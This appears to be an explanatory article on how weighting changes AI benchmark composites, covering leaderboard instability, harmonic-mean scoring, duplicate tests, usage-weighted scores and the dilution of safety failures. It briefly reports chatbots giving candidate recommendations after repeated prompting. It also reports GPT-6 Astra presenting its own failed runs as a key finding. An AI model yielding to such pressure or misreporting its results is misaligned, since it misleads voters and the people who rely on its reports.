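*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into Elo ratings. Its rankings under four weighting schemes were also similar, with every pairwise Spearman correlation above 0.90.

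### Why first place is less secure

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found much more movement at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran this leaderboard for models that anyone can download. It combined six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Sha and Zhao ranked 4,576 models under 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the model that leads with equal weights lost first place.

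The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares are. For six benchmarks, the expected sum of squared weights is $(\alpha+1)/(6\alpha+1)$, and its inverse gives a typical effective number of benchmarks.

| $\alpha$ | Typical effective number of benchmarks | Draws in which the leader changed |
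|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 19% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 63% |

Even with weights close to equal, the leader changed in about one draw in eight. In the last row, one or two benchmarks have most of the weight, so it is not surprising that the leader changes. With $\alpha = 1$, 23 different models came first at least once. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

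Sha and Zhao also removed MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with BBH, a set of reasoning tasks also on the leaderboard, so dropping it should have lost little information. Kendall's $\tau$ between the old and new rankings was 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models, almost a third of the total, moved by more than 100 places.

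A ranking can stay almost the same overall even when its leader changes. Suppose model X scores 80 and 70 on two benchmarks, and model Y scores 72 and 77. With equal weights, X leads 75 to 74.5. If the first benchmark's weight drops below 46.7%, Y takes the lead. If the ranking also includes eleven much weaker models whose order doesn't change, Kendall's $\tau$ between the old and new rankings is 0.974. This is the same as in the worst case for FinTrace, but here the leader has changed.

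Most pairs of models keep their order when the weights change because one model is better on nearly every benchmark. A model that is better on every benchmark stays ahead under any set of positive weights. The leaders often have similar overall scores but different strengths, so their order depends on the weights. The Open LLM Leaderboard was also unusually crowded. Many of its entries were variants of the same models, and a small change in the weights could put any of several nearly equal models first. FinTrace had only 13 models, and the top two were almost four points out of 100 apart.

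The models in all these experiments are old by December 2026. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the new leader was a variant of Qwen2.5, which dates from 2024, and the leaders in FinTrace and BankerToolBench have had several successors. How often reweighting changes the leader depends on the gaps between the models' scores, so the percentages in the table don't apply to today's models.

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than their weights do. When they kept only four of the six benchmarks, Kendall's $\tau$ with the full ranking ranged from 0.764 to 0.943, depending on which four. They measured the effect of random weights by changes in the top-ranked model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Leaving out a benchmark also amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

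*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) provides better support. It used 5,371 scores that AI developers had published for 148 benchmarks, and tested how well composite scores predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks. Expanding the composite from ten benchmarks to all those available raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. Switching between equal weights and weights that account for near-duplicate benchmarks made no measurable difference.

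### When the worst results get the most weight

The closest match to the bums problem is in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which an AI model has to make existing software run faster without breaking it. The score for each task is the model's speed-up divided by a human expert's. A ratio of 1 means that the model matched the expert, and 0.5 means that its version of the program runs half as fast as the expert's. SWE-fficiency combines the ratios with a harmonic mean:

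$$H = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/r_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $r_i$ is the ratio for task $i$, with anything below 0.001 counted as 0.001.

Suppose a model has ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 on four tasks. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, 1 + 1 + 1 + 100 = 103, which gives 0.0388, although the plain average is 0.75. The bad task accounts for 97% of that sum. If the model became twice as fast on all three good tasks, its score would rise only to 0.0394. If it became twice as fast on the bad one, its score would almost double, to 0.075.

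The harmonic mean can also be written as a weighted average, with each task's share of the denominator as its weight:

$$H = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/r_i}{\sum_j 1/r_j}$$

SWE-fficiency's formula weights each task in inverse proportion to the model's result on it, so the covariance between weight and result is negative unless all the results are equal. Siegel could only argue that the heaviest borrowers were probably worse, but in SWE-fficiency the tasks with the most weight are by definition the ones the model did worst on. Models do worst on different tasks, so the same task can have a different weight for each model.

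*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates these weights for eight models, all running in the same agent software. The worst task made up 6.3% to 33.6% of a model's denominator, and the worst ten made up 58.5% to 82.8%. With equal weights, any ten tasks would have made up 2%.

Chen and colleagues then raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so a task with a very low ratio added 2 to the denominator instead of up to 1,000.

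| Model | Official score | Official rank | Score with the cap | Rank with the cap | Tasks faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.904 | 3 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 2 | 0.867 | 5 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 3 | 0.952 | 1 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 4 | 0.944 | 2 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 5 | 0.767 | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 6 | 0.818 | 6 | 185 |
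| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 7 | 0.888 | 4 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 8 | 0.613 | 8 | 38 |

Six of the eight models change places, including the leader, and eight of the 28 pairs reverse, which gives a Kendall's $\tau$ of only 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 beat the expert most often, but the official rule puts them third and fourth because of a few very bad results.

Claude Opus 4.5 led even though one task, with a ratio of 0.00134, made up a third of its denominator. Without that task, it would have scored about 0.34 instead of 0.225. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came second and third. Their denominators differ by about 37, so a single task with a ratio below 0.026 could have decided their order.

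There are good reasons to use a harmonic mean for speeds. If the four programs in the example each take one minute after the expert has improved them, running all four takes four minutes with the expert's versions and 103 minutes with the model's. For somebody who has to wait for all of them, 4/103 is the right comparison. A company may also care more about avoiding one disastrous slowdown than about many small gains. Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalize severe failures, but they object that readers can't tell from the score whether a model is generally slow or has failed badly on a few tasks.

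The waiting-time argument assumes that the expert's versions of all the programs take equally long to run, and there is no reason to expect that of real software. SWE-fficiency's treatment of failures also gives some tasks more weight. It counts a failed or incorrect attempt as no change to the program, so the ratio is one divided by the expert's speed-up. A failure therefore adds 500 to the denominator if the expert made the program 500 times faster, but only 2 if the expert doubled its speed. Failures count most on programs that were originally much slower than the expert's version.

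Mistakes in those tasks would be especially damaging. Chen and colleagues reran the expert solutions on four types of machine, and 87 of the 498 didn't always meet the benchmark's standard for a reliable improvement. They don't report whether the most heavily weighted tasks were among the 87, so we can't tell from their results whether those tasks are sound.

The scoring rule explains only part of the disagreement between benchmarks. GSO, which also tests how well models speed up software, counts the share of tasks on which a model matches or beats the expert. Its ranking of the same eight models had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with SWE-fficiency's. Applying GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results raised the correlation to 0.76, so much of the disagreement came from the rule and the rest from the tasks.

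### Near-copies of the same test

A skill gains weight in a composite score when someone adds another test of it, much as a borrower gains weight in a bond index by issuing more bonds. Suppose a composite gives equal weight to three tests, one each for coding, law and mathematics. If its designer adds two more coding tests that rank models almost identically to the first, coding rises from one-third of the score to 60%, while law and mathematics fall to 20% each. Unlike a borrower, the designer may not notice that the weights have changed.

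Weighting categories equally doesn't prevent this, because the categories may overlap. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can operate software tools, has 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found that they form only seven groups. Three categories test much the same skill in different programming languages. Six others belong to a single group, which would have 30% of the weight if each category counted equally but only 14% if each group did.

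Sha and Zhao measure overlap across a set of tests with a version of the effective number. They break the differences between models into independent patterns and use each pattern's share of the variance as its weight. The effective number for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard was 1.7.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposes a remedy from game theory. In a simplified version, one player picks a model to get a high score, and an opponent picks a test to keep the score low. Each player chooses at random, using the probabilities that serve them best, and the opponent's probabilities become the test weights. Suppose model X scores 90 in coding and 50 in law, and model Y scores 60 and 80. The opponent then picks each test half the time, and both models average 70. Adding a copy of the coding test would put X ahead by 77 to 67 under equal weights. In the game,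 the copy gives the opponent no new way to lower the score, so the two coding tests share the original 50% and the models stay level.

One drawback, as the example shows, is that the method often declares a tie between models with different strengths. It also tends to give difficult tests more weight, because the opponent tries to lower scores, and a test may be difficult because its answer key is wrong.

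Lin and Lin reduce a benchmark's weight when its written description resembles those of others. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, from which they calculate a similarity $k_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of benchmarks. Before rescaling, the weight of benchmark $i$ is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k_{ij}}$$

where the sum includes the benchmark's similarity to itself, which is 1. A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of 1, and three identical ones get one-third each. If a new benchmark has a similarity of $k$ to one existing benchmark and none to the rest, it adds $(1-k)/(1+k)$ to the total weight. That is zero for an exact copy and one-third when $k$ is 0.5.

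Lin and Lin tested the method by adding copies of existing benchmarks to their data on 354 model configurations. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new weights. The copies therefore had a small effect on the typical model even without the correction, though models at the top could still have changed places.

Missing scores can undo the benefit of this weighting. In the example with three coding tests, each gets a weight of one-third, while law and mathematics get 1 each. If a developer reports only one of the coding tests, coding makes up 14% of that model's score instead of 33%. Lin and Lin solved this by recalculating the weights for each model from the benchmarks its developer had reported. Descriptions of tests also don't reliably show how much they overlap. Sha and Zhao found that the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, which range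 from physics to the humanities, had an average correlation of 0.95 with one another.

*PhysicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in engineering design and simulation, uses its results to detect overlap between metrics. It gives each metric a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the sum of that metric's correlations with the others. Two identical metrics that are uncorrelated with a third get 0.5 each, and the third gets 1.

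Giving less weight to correlated metrics handles copies well, but it can give too much weight to noise. Suppose eight metrics measure ability reasonably well and correlate at 0.7 with one another, while a ninth is random. The eight get a weight of 0.17 each and the random one gets 1, which is 42% of the total. The Epoch Capabilities Index would give the random metric almost no influence.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024) that the more the tasks in a benchmark differ in how they order models, the more the overall ranking shifts after changes that shouldn't matter. If all the tasks produce the same order, the weights make no difference, but one task would have been enough. Removing near-duplicate tests makes a composite more diverse, so the weights of the remaining tests matter more.

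Sha and Zhao calculated how well one score can represent two benchmarks that disagree. If the benchmarks have a correlation of $r$, no weighted average with positive weights can correlate above $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$ with both. For MMLU-Pro and BBH, the limit is 0.99. In a subset of 188 well-known models, a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64, so the limit is 0.42. Anyone choosing among those models would learn more from the two separate scores than from any weighted average.

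## What records of AI use show about weighting by deployment

Anyone who still wants a single score can base its weights on records of what people do with AI. This deployment weighting can apply to tasks or to models. Weighting tasks by their share of use estimates how well one model would serve a typical user, while weighting models by their share of users estimates what the public gets from all the models together.

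### What people use AI for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes usage statistics in the Anthropic Economic Index. An automated classifier labels the conversations, and Anthropic releases the totals. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) labelled each conversation by its main output. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

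In OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified messages from more than a million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. By the end of the period, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

The weight that programming would get depends heavily on the service and on what the researchers count.

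| Service and period | What the researchers counted | Programming's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations, by task | 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations, by output | About 17% |
| ChatGPT, to June 2025 | Messages, by topic | 4.2% |

The 35% comes from a report on the March edition in The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. The June figure is lower partly because a conversation about code may end in an explanation. The June figure also covers only the chat product and Cowork, an agent for office work, not Claude Code, the company's programming agent. ChatGPT has a broader range of users. A score weighted by tasks on Claude.ai would give programming about eight times as much weight as one weighted by ChatGPT's records.

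The weights also depend on which days are measured. Personal conversations rise from about 35% of Claude chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier editions each used a single week of data, which could have included a similar peak.

No single task dominates. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. The February figure implies an effective number of tasks between 28 and 277. It would be close to 28 if one task had nearly all of the 19%, and close to 277 if the ten had equal shares and all the other tasks were tiny. Even 28 is far above the effective number of countries in the WGBI, which is 4.8. But similar tasks form large blocks. Programming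 alone has a 35% share, so the effective number of broad subjects can't be higher than about eight.

Some of the fall from 24% to 19% may come from relabelling. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) notes that the March edition switched to a newer set of occupation codes.

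### Conversations, words and money

Weighting by tokens instead of conversations gives long jobs more weight. Among work conversations in the June data, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times as many. Building one app would therefore count at least as much as 15 explanations.

Counting tokens also gives more weight to well-paid work. Anthropic split work conversations into three equal groups by the typical wage of the occupation that does the task. A typical conversation in the top group used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the bottom group. With only those two groups, the top one would have half the weight by conversations and roughly two-thirds by tokens. But tokens are a poor measure of the value of any particular job. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants,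 yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

Weighting services by revenue instead of users can change programming's share of AI use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Suppose ChatGPT has ten users for every Claude user, and programming makes up 35% of Claude use and 4.2% of ChatGPT use. Programming would then make up 7% of their combined use when weighted by users, and 23% when weighted by revenue. The true share by revenue is probably higher, because much of Anthropic's income comes from developers and companies, who use Claude for programming more than ordinary chat users do.

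### Scores weighted by the work people do

Some test makers start from occupations instead of usage logs. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for six professional fields that weight each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks, using categories similar to those in O*NET. One evaluation may represent several capabilities, so the table gives each evaluation's total weight.

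| Field | AA-Omniscience | AA-Briefcase | HLE-Diamond | AutomationBench-AA | GDP.pdf | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% | – |
| Strategy and operations | 30% | 30% | – | 35% | 5% | – |
| Legal | 45% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 10% | – |
| Healthcare and medical | 35% | 25% | 10% | 15% | – | 15% |
| Engineering | 30% | 15% | 20% | – | – | 35% |
| Economics | 30% | 30% | 25% | – | 15% | – |

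The fields share most of their tests. Moving only 10 points of weight would turn the finance index into the legal one, although the knowledge questions in AA-Omniscience cover different subjects. The weights reflect the profession better than the tests do. For example, the legal index's "agentic tool use" score comes from customer support and operations workflows. All the weights are multiples of 5%, so they must involve some rounding or judgement as well as counts of tasks.

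OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, uses economic size to choose the jobs it tests. OpenAI took nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of American GDP, then picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each sector, 44 in all. Experienced workers wrote 30 tasks per occupation, and experts compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Since every occupation has 30 tasks, economic size affects only whether an occupation is included, not its weight, much as a credit rating affects only whether a government's bonds are in the WGBI.

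Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* cautions that these occupations are far from representative of the American workforce, because they mostly involve computer work. Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found the same gap in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, which sorts 452 public benchmarks into O*NET's 41 general work activities. There were no benchmarks for physical and managerial activities, so no weighting scheme could account for them.

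SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, calls it a mistake to choose benchmark subjects by share of GDP or from O*NET (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). It argues that AI affects the economy very unevenly and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Its own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. That selection is sensible for tracking what the most expensive models are worth to the customers who need them, but it would be a bad guide to what AI can do for an estate agent.

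### Two models that swap places

Epoch AI publishes versions of its capabilities index for particular subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and 164 on software engineering when OpenAI released it, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 on software engineering.

Suppose a buyer averages the two scores, with weight $x$ on software engineering and $1-x$ on the overall index. GPT-6 Astra gets $166-2x$ and Claude Fable 5.1 gets $164+3x$, so Claude leads if $x$ is above 0.4.

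| Weight on software engineering | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal weights) | 165.0 | 165.5 |
| 35% (programming on Claude.ai) | 165.3 | 165.1 |
| 4.2% (programming on ChatGPT) | 165.9 | 164.1 |

Claude leads only when the weights are equal. It loses that lead under usage weights, even those drawn from its own maker's service. The calculation understates the role of programming, because the overall index already includes some programming, and a gap of half a point is too small to mean much. Epoch AI also revises its scores as new results arrive. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 166.

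### Whether people use AI mostly where it works

Weighting scores by usage would create a bums problem only if models did worst at the tasks people give them most. There is good reason to expect the opposite, because people can stop giving models a task when the answers are bad, whereas a borrower in trouble may need to borrow more.

Suppose people need help with three tasks equally often, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. If they use the model in proportion to its success, the tasks get weights of 50%, 33% and 17%. The average success rate is 60% with equal weights and 70% with usage weights. In general, if use is proportional to success,

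$$\sum_i w_i q_i = \bar q + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar q}$$

where $q_i$ is the success rate on task $i$ and $\bar q$ the plain average. The variance here is 600, and 600/60 gives the extra 10 points. This is the reverse of SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to a model's worst results.

Now suppose people give up on the hardest task entirely. The other two get 60% and 40% of the weight, and the average rises to 78%. If a better model later succeeds at the hardest task 60% of the time, people return to it, and the average drops to about 73%. The usage-weighted score falls even though the model has improved at one task and is no worse at the others.

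Real success rates by task are harder to find. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic analysed a million Claude.ai conversations and a million transcripts from its developer interface (API), all from November 2025, for the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index. Claude succeeded on 66% of college-level tasks, according to Learn Anthropic's *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). Anthropic found that success rates were lower on tasks that take humans longer. However, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) explains that Claude itself judged whether it had completed each task. Any mistakes it missed would therefore count as successes.

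The January edition also contains some evidence against the selection argument. People used Claude for tasks that require more skill than work in the economy as a whole, and Claude succeeds less often at complex tasks. Claude's users may therefore bring it harder work than a random sample would contain. Skilled work also saves more time when the model succeeds, so people may accept more failures. Anthropic reports a twelvefold speed-up for college-level tasks and a ninefold one for high-school-level tasks. It roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity once it took failures into account.

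Tests built from work that people did without AI give much lower success rates. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark came out. Selection can explain only part of the difference between 15.8% and 66%, because the projects are long and the human judges are stricter than a model grading its own work.

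AI also scores low on the long business projects in AA-Briefcase. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Artificial Analysis gives AA-Briefcase 15% to 30% of the weight in its profession indexes. Weighting by the work people have to do can therefore emphasize tasks that AI does badly, even if weighting by AI use doesn't.

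Selection can also affect who remains in the data. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the gap remained after Anthropic controlled for the task, model, country and type of use. People may learn to use Claude better, but Business Data Solutions notes that the March edition also considers survivorship bias. Users who kept getting poor results may have left before reaching six months' experience, in which case later samples would not include their failures.

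Usage records contain no entries for tasks that people have given up on. Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users suggests which tasks may be missing. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers mostly use Claude for other things. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge of context.

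Low use doesn't always mean the model fails at a task, though. In the same survey, people thought AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic observed Claude users in their occupations giving it. The survey overrepresented heavy users, which may explain some of the gap. People may also avoid AI because of cost, habit or an employer's rules. Usage records can't distinguish tasks the model fails at from tasks nobody has tried.

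Test designers often select in the opposite direction, removing tasks that AI already does well. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a test of AI on Epoch AI's own work. They removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. That success also led Epoch AI to partly automate the work, which added it to the usage records.

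### Weighting chatbots by their users

A test of chatbots on voting questions shows how much the choice of weights matters when the constituents are models. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voters' questions on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR, 2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026).

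The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four (Perplexity and three Google products) must have averaged about 7%. The table applies two invented sets of user shares to these rates.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Other four | Wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
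| Equal weights | 14% | 14% | 14% | 57% | 13.9% |
| A public that mostly uses ChatGPT | 50% | 3% | 7% | 40% | 10.6% |
| A workplace that mostly uses Copilot | 20% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 19.3% |

If most people use ChatGPT, the chatbots with the highest error rates have few users, so weighting by users lowers the average error rate and there is no bums problem. The workplace that relies on Copilot does have the problem, because a chatbot with a high error rate has half the users.

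Weighting by users also changes which chatbots produce the most errors. In the test, Claude and Copilot accounted for three-quarters of the clear errors. Among the public, which mostly uses ChatGPT, they would account for about a quarter of the wrong or outdated answers and ChatGPT for almost half, even though ChatGPT's error rate is below the test's average. Fixing ChatGPT would therefore help the most voters, but a person choosing a chatbot would still need to compare each chatbot's error rate.

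The number of users is only a rough guide to the number of voting questions. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one week of September, which is too few to affect a usage-weighted score. Questions about voting logistics may be more common. Google's AI Overviews appear above ordinary search results, so they may reach many voters who never chose to use a chatbot.

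Anthropic also objected that the testers had done some of the research through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web internally and found them similar. If that internal comparison is sound, the API alone can't explain Claude's high error rate. But most voters use the website, so if the two versions differed, weighting the API's error rate by the website's number of users would not give an accurate figure for either.

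OpenAI made a similar argument about a separate test in which NPR pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts. An OpenAI spokesperson said the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This is in effect a request to weight the results by deployment, and it is a fair point about averages. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks a rule against recommending candidates has to work every time. If so, how often voters push that hard is irrelevant.

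### One employer's own work

Organisations can test models on their own work instead of relying on others' usage records. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its staff marked the results against the standards they apply to human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

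Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A report with a mistake like that can still earn many of the available points if all criteria count equally.

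Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A high rank on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can do this employer's work without a person checking and correcting it.

The October test had only 11 tasks, and Epoch AI's work is unusual because few employers need staff to plan experiments on AI models. The models in that test did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that required judgement, so an employer with more routine tasks might get better results.

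## What weighting by use does to safety scores

Deployment weighting counts every conversation equally, so a danger that arises in few conversations hardly affects the score. Siegel worried that bond indices have the opposite problem, with the worst borrowers getting the most weight.

### How ordinary use dilutes dangerous failures

Suppose people have a million conversations with an AI model. Of these, 999,000 are ordinary, and the model fails in 0.01% of them. The other 1,000 are high-risk, perhaps because the user is suicidal or wants help with a weapon, and the model fails in 20% of them.

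| | Original traffic | Ordinary traffic doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 999,000 | 1,998,000 |
| High-risk conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary failures | 99.9 | 199.8 |
| High-risk failures | 200 | 200 |
| Overall failure rate | 0.030% | 0.020% |

You can't tell from the overall rate of 0.030% that the model fails one high-risk user in five. A company could also report a falling failure rate just because more people were asking for things like recipes. When ordinary traffic doubles, the rate drops by a third, even though the model is the same and the number of failures rises from about 300 to about 400.

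The covariance identity describes how this case differs from bonds. The plain average of the two groups' failure rates is about 10%, and weighting by use cuts it to 0.030% because nearly all the weight is on the safe group. The effective number of groups is 1.002, so the average is about as concentrated as it could be, but here the concentration makes the model look better instead of worse.

Severity weighting counts each failure by the harm it could do. If a high-risk failure counts as much as 100 ordinary ones, the high-risk group contributes 20,000 of the original total of about 20,100, or 99.5%. But severity weights don't stop the dilution if the company still divides by the number of conversations. Doubling the ordinary traffic would halve the severity-weighted rate, from 2.01 to 1.01 points per 100 conversations. The undivided total would rise slightly, to about 20,200, which better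 describes what happened.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of risky request by how common that kind is in real use. The paper estimates how common each kind is from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of requests for sexual content. WildChat has over 100 times as many conversations about sex as about self-harm, so the method gives 11 failures per million conversations for self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. (The paper prints the equivalent of 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) Both figures are probably too high, because many WildChat conversations on these subjects must be harmless. Even so, self-harm failures would have almost no effect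 on a use-weighted total.

### What current safety scores count

Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 79% of them, the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more carefully balanced benchmarks, run by the industry association MLCommons. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. A group of AI evaluators marks every response as violating or not, and the overall grade depends on the violating share of all responses. Because each hazard has the same number of prompts, this share equals the average of the violating shares for the individual hazards.

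Weighting hazards equally protects rare ones from dilution, but it also treats them all as equally bad. Financial advice without a disclaimer counts as much as instructions for making nerve gas. The top grade, Excellent, allows 0.1% of responses to be violating, or 12 out of 12,000. If all 12 were about weapons, the failure rate on that hazard would be 1.2%. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, so a reader who checked the weapons grade would see the problem.

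Stanford University's HELM Safety averages the scores on five existing benchmarks. The table shows the size of each benchmark, as listed in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), and the weight each would have if all the items were pooled.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Weight in HELM Safety | Weight if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 20% | 59.5% |
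| AnthropicRedTeam | Attempts to provoke harmful answers | 38,961 | 20% | 39.6% |
| XSTest | Harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful | 450 | 20% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, including fraud and violence | 321 | 20% | 0.3% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Plainly dangerous requests | 100 | 20% | 0.1% |

Pooling would turn HELM Safety into a test of social bias and one collection of attacks. Equal weights avoid this, but each benchmark's nominal 20% weight is still misleading. *SimpleSafetyTests*, from the Stanford lab AIMS, lists the smallest benchmark as saturated, meaning that models have little room left to improve, so its effective weight in a comparison of good models must be well below 20%. HELM Safety also has no severity weights. Its mix of benchmarks is unlikely to change, since systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that Stanford stopped adding evaluations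 to the official HELM leaderboards on 1 June 2026.

The weights in AIR-Bench depend on how lawyers and regulators classify risks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes 314 detailed risk categories from government regulations and company policies. Each category has 5 to 10 basic prompts, and each prompt is rewritten once in an uncommon dialect and once with a claim that some authority approved of the request, for a total of 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category. A subject that regulations split into ten categories therefore has roughly ten times as many prompts as one they treat as a single category. The score is the share of prompts that a model refuses, however severe the request. Because the categories are similar in size, scoring all the prompts together should give nearly the same result as averaging the 314 category scores.

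AI developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, includes a test called Challenging Prompts, which uses real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The card gives a separate result for each kind of harm, so a category with many prompts can't dilute the result for another, but within a category every unsafe response counts the same.

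In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested their company's security filter, which is meant to catch malicious instructions before they reach a model, on 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets. They warn that pooled results are "dominated by the bigger sources". The filter caught 95.4% of attacks in the pooled data but 92.7% when every dataset counted equally, so the share it missed rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

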